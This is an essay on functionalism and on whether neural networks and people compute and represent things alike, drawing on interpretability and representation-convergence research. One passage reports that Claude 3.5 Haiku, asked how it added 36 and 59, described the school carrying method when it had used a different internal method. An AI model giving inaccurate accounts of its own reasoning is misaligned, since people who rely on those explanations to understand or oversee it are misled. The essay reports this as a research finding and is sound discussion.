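Many philosophers are functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does (how it relates to inputs, outputs and other mental states), not by what it is made of. If so, neurons and silicon could support the same mind. Functionalists often appeal to Turing, reasoning that minds are computational systems and that a Turing machine can completely describe any computational system. Since the machine's rule table doesn't specify materials, they conclude that it should be possible to define a mind without specifying them either.

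Eliasmith (2002), in *The Myth of the Turing Machine*, objects that "computational system" in this argument can mean either a physical object that computes, such as a brain, or the computation itself. A rule table completely describes the computation, but not the object that performs it.

Functionalists can answer that only the computation matters to the mind. Eliasmith replies with an example of two computers that have to decide whether an approaching object is a friend or an enemy. One takes less than a second and the other nearly ten minutes. They compute the same function, but if the object is an enemy, the slower computer may be destroyed before it finishes.

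Eliasmith is right that computing the same function isn't enough to make two implementations equivalent, but his example shows only that speed matters. Faster parts can make up for a slow design, as they could for Kelly's different materials. Eliasmith also claims, more strongly, that two implementations aren't usefully equivalent unless they are almost identical. He bases this on Kolmogorov's work and a 1992 paper by LeCun and John Denker, reasoning that a program written for one computer needs an emulator to run on another. But Kolmogorov's result is about the length of programs. An emulator adds a fixed number of bits, and that number doesn't determine how much it slows a program down.

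His other argument is that nobody could test whether two unfamiliar objects carry out the same computation. He imagines two adding machines, one made of water pipes and one of silicon, both built from the same table of four states. An investigator who started from the molecules would get two very complicated descriptions and might never find the four states. But the investigator could probably match the table to a machine built at random, given enough freedom to choose which physical conditions count as states.

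The usual reply is that a correct description must also predict how the machine would respond to other inputs or to interference. If an investigator blocks the pipe that supposedly represents the second state, the water machine should go wrong in the way the table predicts. A match found by relabelling a random machine would almost certainly fail that test. Turing's theorem doesn't determine which description of a brain is right, but experiments can at least rule out wrong ones. Such experiments are much easier on artificial neural networks, where researchers can read and change every number.

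### Two ways to add on a clock

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do clock arithmetic, in which numbers start again after reaching a limit. On an ordinary clock the limit is 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. The networks used a limit of 59.

Most of the networks learnt to place the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Some then added the angles. For example, ten o'clock is 300° clockwise from the top and three o'clock is 90°. Together they make 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, or one o'clock. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock procedure.

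Other networks used the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. On an ordinary clock, 12 and 1, 11 and 2, and 10 and 3 all add up to 1, and the midpoints of these pairs lie on one line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the line closest to the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues call this the pizza procedure because the lines cut the circle into slices.

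The pizza procedure fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still cause errors. The networks reduce the problem by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. A pizza network restricted to one circle got 33% of the sums right, and with three circles it got 91%.

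This weakness also helps identify which procedure a network uses, because a pizza network gives the right answer a lower score when the two numbers are far apart on its circle, and a clock network doesn't. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a pizza network, a formula for the pizza procedure explained about 99% of the variance in its scores. A formula for the clock procedure explained about 75%, although the network wasn't using it. So a wrong account of how a network works can still fit its output fairly well.

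Small differences in design determined which procedure a network learnt. The clock procedure requires multiplying two numbers, which can be done by attention, the step that combines information from different tokens. The pizza network had a simplified form of attention that couldn't do this. As the researchers varied the strength of attention, the procedure that networks learnt changed sharply from one to the other, and some networks learnt more complicated procedures.

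At a more abstract level, though, the clock and pizza procedures may be the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that both kinds of network use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that you can identify any whole number from 0 to 59 from its remainders after division by 3, 4 and 5. For example, only 59 has remainders of 2, 3 and 4. In the networks, each group of neurons gives higher scores to a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and only the right answer scores well with every group.

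So whether two systems are strongly equivalent depends on how finely we describe their procedures. We need to know about the midpoints to predict which sums a network will get wrong, but not to explain why several circles work better than one.

### Whether networks come to represent the world alike

Nobody can yet work out the whole procedure a large network follows, so researchers often compare networks' representations instead. A representation is the list of numbers that a network produces internally for an input such as a picture or a sentence. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as AI models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality.

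To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with the language model, then scored the match as the fraction of the ten neighbours that were the same. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had representations that were more similar to each other.

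"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three reasons why different models come to represent data in similar ways. The main one is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so models that learn more tasks have fewer ways to differ. The others are that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation and that training favours simple solutions.

The highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1. With 1,024 pictures, unrelated models would score about 0.01, so the agreement was real, but more than eight in ten neighbours differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether this mismatch was noise or a major difference. They also acknowledged that AI researchers often try to imitate human thinking and choose designs that suit the available chips. AI models might therefore converge even if other kinds of intelligence are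 possible.

Shared neighbours don't show how a network uses its representations. A clock network and a pizza network can place the numbers around the same circle, so that each number has the same neighbours in both, and still add differently.

Several later papers question how much the models agree. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that large networks can look alike by chance. Wider networks produce longer lists of numbers, which raises some similarity scores even when the data are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and counted only agreement beyond what the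 shuffled data produced.

The correction affected some measures much more than others. One common measure, CKA, compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models are becoming more alike in which inputs they represent as close to each other, but not in how close those inputs are.

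You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. They looked at the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. More capable models shared more of these links, even after the correction. But when they also required the links to have similar lengths, the agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

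Comparing nearest neighbours also becomes a stricter test as the number of inputs grows. In a collection of a thousand pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be the only other car. In a collection of millions, its nearest neighbour in a vision model might be a different car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million inputs, and the agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Longer captions improved the agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words.

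Koepke and colleagues think that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. They compare the models to animals that sense different parts of the same world, such as ticks, which rely on warmth, and bats, which rely on echoes. Vision models closely resembled one another in their tests, so the gap between vision and language models may be due more to the type of data than to any difference in intelligence.

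Some of the similarity may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA score of 0.864 for language models with random parameters and 0.612 for trained ones. Network size can inflate CKA scores, so the higher figure may be partly an artefact, but that would also make a raw CKA score poor evidence that trained models have learnt the same thing. The paper found most of the agreement in how models process their input, before they decide on an answer. The agreement was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

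*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence that representations converge as overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what they converge towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores can reflect accidental correlations rather than shared meaning, and that researchers need to study what a representation does within the whole system.

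### Matches with the brain

Researchers also compare language models with brains. In a typical study, people listen to a story in a brain scanner while a language model processes the same words. The researchers use part of the data to fit a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers to the activity at each point in the brain, then test whether the same weights predict the activity during the rest of the story. The predictions are often much better than chance, especially when they use numbers from the model's middle layers.

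If brains and models are converging on the same representation, better models should match brains more closely. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), this would mean that larger models match better than smaller ones, models trained on many tasks better than those trained on a few, and models that handle images as well as text better than those that handle only text.

Even a very good match would not show what procedure the brain uses. The weights can pick out any information in the model's numbers, whether or not the model uses it, and the clock formula fitted the pizza network fairly well. A match also doesn't show that brains are trained to predict the next word, as language models are. Huh and colleagues cite a suggestion by Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth that models match brains because the models' representations are useful for many purposes, not because the two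 do the same task.

### A workspace in a language model

Changing a representation and watching what happens gives stronger evidence. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Anthropic's models have a structure resembling the one in global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness that the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s. According to the theory, the brain has many specialised systems that mostly work separately. A person becomes conscious of information when a shared workspace makes it available to all of these systems, letting the person talk about it, reason with it or act on it.

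Gurnee and colleagues looked for representations that a model could readily put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the model's internal numbers would affect the chance of each token appearing, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the results over a thousand prompts to find patterns that make a word more likely across contexts. They call this method the Jacobian lens and the patterns it finds the J-space.

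The J-space was important for reasoning as well as speech. In one experiment, a model was reading a passage in Spanish when researchers replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked about the passage, the model said it was in French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and named the franc as the old currency. But it continued the passage in Spanish. The model evidently used the pattern to answer questions about the language but didn't need it to write fluent Spanish. Anthropic says that when the researchers blocked the J-space, the model still interacted normally but lost its higher-order functions.

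The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, commented on the work at Anthropic's invitation. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the finding a landmark but list several differences from the brain. When a person becomes aware of something, activity spreads suddenly through much of the brain about a quarter of a second after the thing appears. In later tests, the model did something similar when it switched quickly to one interpretation of ambiguous evidence, but nobody has yet shown that the underlying process is the same. The J-space also seems to hold around six separate ideas at a time, while estimates for human working memory are usually three or four.

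Signals in the brain also travel in loops, which can keep a thought active without new input. A transformer has no such loops, though it can process its own output on its next pass. Dehaene and Naccache identify consciousness with the entry of information into a workspace, so they consider some biological details, such as whether the workspace has its own type of cell, largely irrelevant to whether machines can be conscious. Anyone who thinks consciousness depends on living tissue will disagree. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

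The Jacobian lens can also miss concepts, because it finds only those that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Researchers can't use it on a brain, because they would have to calculate the effect of tiny changes throughout the brain. The comparison is therefore between what the two workspaces do, not between measurements of the same kind.

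### Adding one way and explaining another

Asking a model how it reached an answer is not a reliable way to find out. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the total, while another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

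The model had probably learnt to add from examples of sums, and to explain addition from text in which people described the school method. Nothing in its training required its explanation to match the method it used. Research at MIT, summarised by IAIFI, an AI and physics institute, describes another unfamiliar method, in which some language models place numbers along a corkscrew shape and add by rotating it. A corkscrew looks like a circle from one end, so this method resembles the clock procedure.

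People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then secretly swapped some of the photographs and asked people to explain their choices. Most people didn't notice the swap, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. So the mismatch between method and explanation doesn't set models apart from people. The methods models use might set them apart, although people who are good at mental arithmetic use plenty of shortcuts too.

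Neural networks and people differ more clearly in how they learn. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that included a 1, and then on sums that included a 2. As the network learnt the second set, it quickly lost the ability to do the first. Children don't forget how to add 1 when they learn to add 2. Developers of language models reduce the problem by mixing subjects during training, and they usually leave the parameters unchanged while people use the model.

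People can remember an event for years after experiencing it once. A leading theory is that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores the event quickly and then replays it, so that other parts of the brain can absorb it gradually without losing older knowledge. A language model with a file of notes can also recall an event, but storing it changes only the file, not the network. Dehaene and Naccache are cautious about comparing models with people, partly because models lack bodies and lasting memories of events.

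### The space of possible minds

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman wrote that he expected many separate divisions in what he called the space of possible minds, since a system can have one ability and lack another. He argued that the difference between things with minds and things without them is neither a single boundary nor a smooth scale. On his view, two minds could be on the same side of some divisions and on opposite sides of others.

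Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning about the dangers of AI, used the same idea in 2008 to argue against assuming that an AI would resemble people. All people inherit nearly the same brain design, so they occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds. He noted that a trillion bits could describe up to 2 to the power of a trillion different minds, and that a single exception would disprove a claim about all of them.

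This is a good reason not to assume that an AI would share human motives, but the size of the space doesn't show how much generally intelligent minds differ, just as the number of possible problems didn't. Some claims hold for every program in the space, such as Turing's result that no program can always determine whether another will stop. If Huh and colleagues are right that each extra task reduces the number of workable representations, minds that can do almost everything may be more alike than minds in general.

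In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, contrasted animals with language models, which he called ghosts. Evolution shaped animals to survive in a physical world full of other animals, while developers train models to imitate human text, then to solve set problems and please users. Karpathy concluded that language models are the first non-animal intelligence people have encountered, and that people should expect them to work differently.

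Different origins can produce similar designs. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses had very simple eyes at most, yet both now have eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina. But in people, nerve fibres run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they pass through it, while in octopuses they run behind it. Language models are also more closely connected to people than octopuses are, because they learn from what people have written.

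### Requirements at several levels

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues that computing is only one level at which to describe general intelligence. Drawing also on anthropology, economics and law, Bakshi lists 23 requirements for general intelligence. One is that a mind's symbols must refer to things in the world. Bakshi argues that without this, an AI's words would be connected only to other words, and it couldn't serve as a witness or make a contract.

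Bakshi claims that none of these requirements reduces to another, relying on an argument the philosopher Jerry Fodor made in 1974. Coins, banknotes and numbers in a bank's computer are all money but have little in common physically, so a law of economics about money can't be translated into a simple law of physics. Bakshi concludes that neither a single advance in design nor scaling alone can produce AGI.

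The conclusion doesn't follow from the lack of reduction alone. A child who learns to talk can soon bargain and make promises, although economists and lawyers describe these in different terms. So one change can meet requirements at several levels. Bakshi also admits that humans are the only known example of general intelligence, which makes it hard to tell what every such mind needs from what people happen to have. For example, someone stranded alone for life could learn many things without ever making a contract.

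Fodor's argument also counts against treating every difference in mechanism as a difference in kind. If money can be metal or electronic, a workspace might consist of neurons or of patterns in a language model. Eliasmith thinks Turing's work can't establish this possibility, and he is right that it needs other evidence.

### Which similarities matter

Jewellers use the name "jade" for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. The difference may not matter to someone choosing a green bracelet, but a chemist who had studied only jadeite would be wrong to assume that nephrite has the same composition. Grouping things as one kind is useful when what we learn about some of them holds for the others, and whether it does depends on what we want to know.

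Minds shouldn't have to use identical procedures to count as the same kind of intelligence. People with aphantasia can't form mental images, yet they can often solve puzzles about rotated shapes as well as other people do, apparently by a different method. We don't conclude that they have a different kind of intelligence, so the same sort of difference shouldn't be enough to separate people from AI systems.

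Weak equivalence on a set of tests is too loose a standard, as the adding device with the stored list of sums showed. To predict when a system will fail, we need to know its procedure in enough detail to see where failures come from, as with the pizza network and opposite numbers. To judge whether two minds could come to understand the same things, we would need to know how each forms new ideas and corrects bad ones, and similar representations of cars and birds are weak evidence about that.

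Better evidence would be a theory of human thought that correctly predicted something new about a model. Dehaene and Naccache provided a small example when they suggested testing whether a model, like people, does worse at one task while keeping something else in mind. When Gurnee and colleagues had the model hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, its performance fell moderately. A similar test for learning might check whether a person and a model, after discovering that a belief they have long relied on is false, each correct the other beliefs that depended on it.
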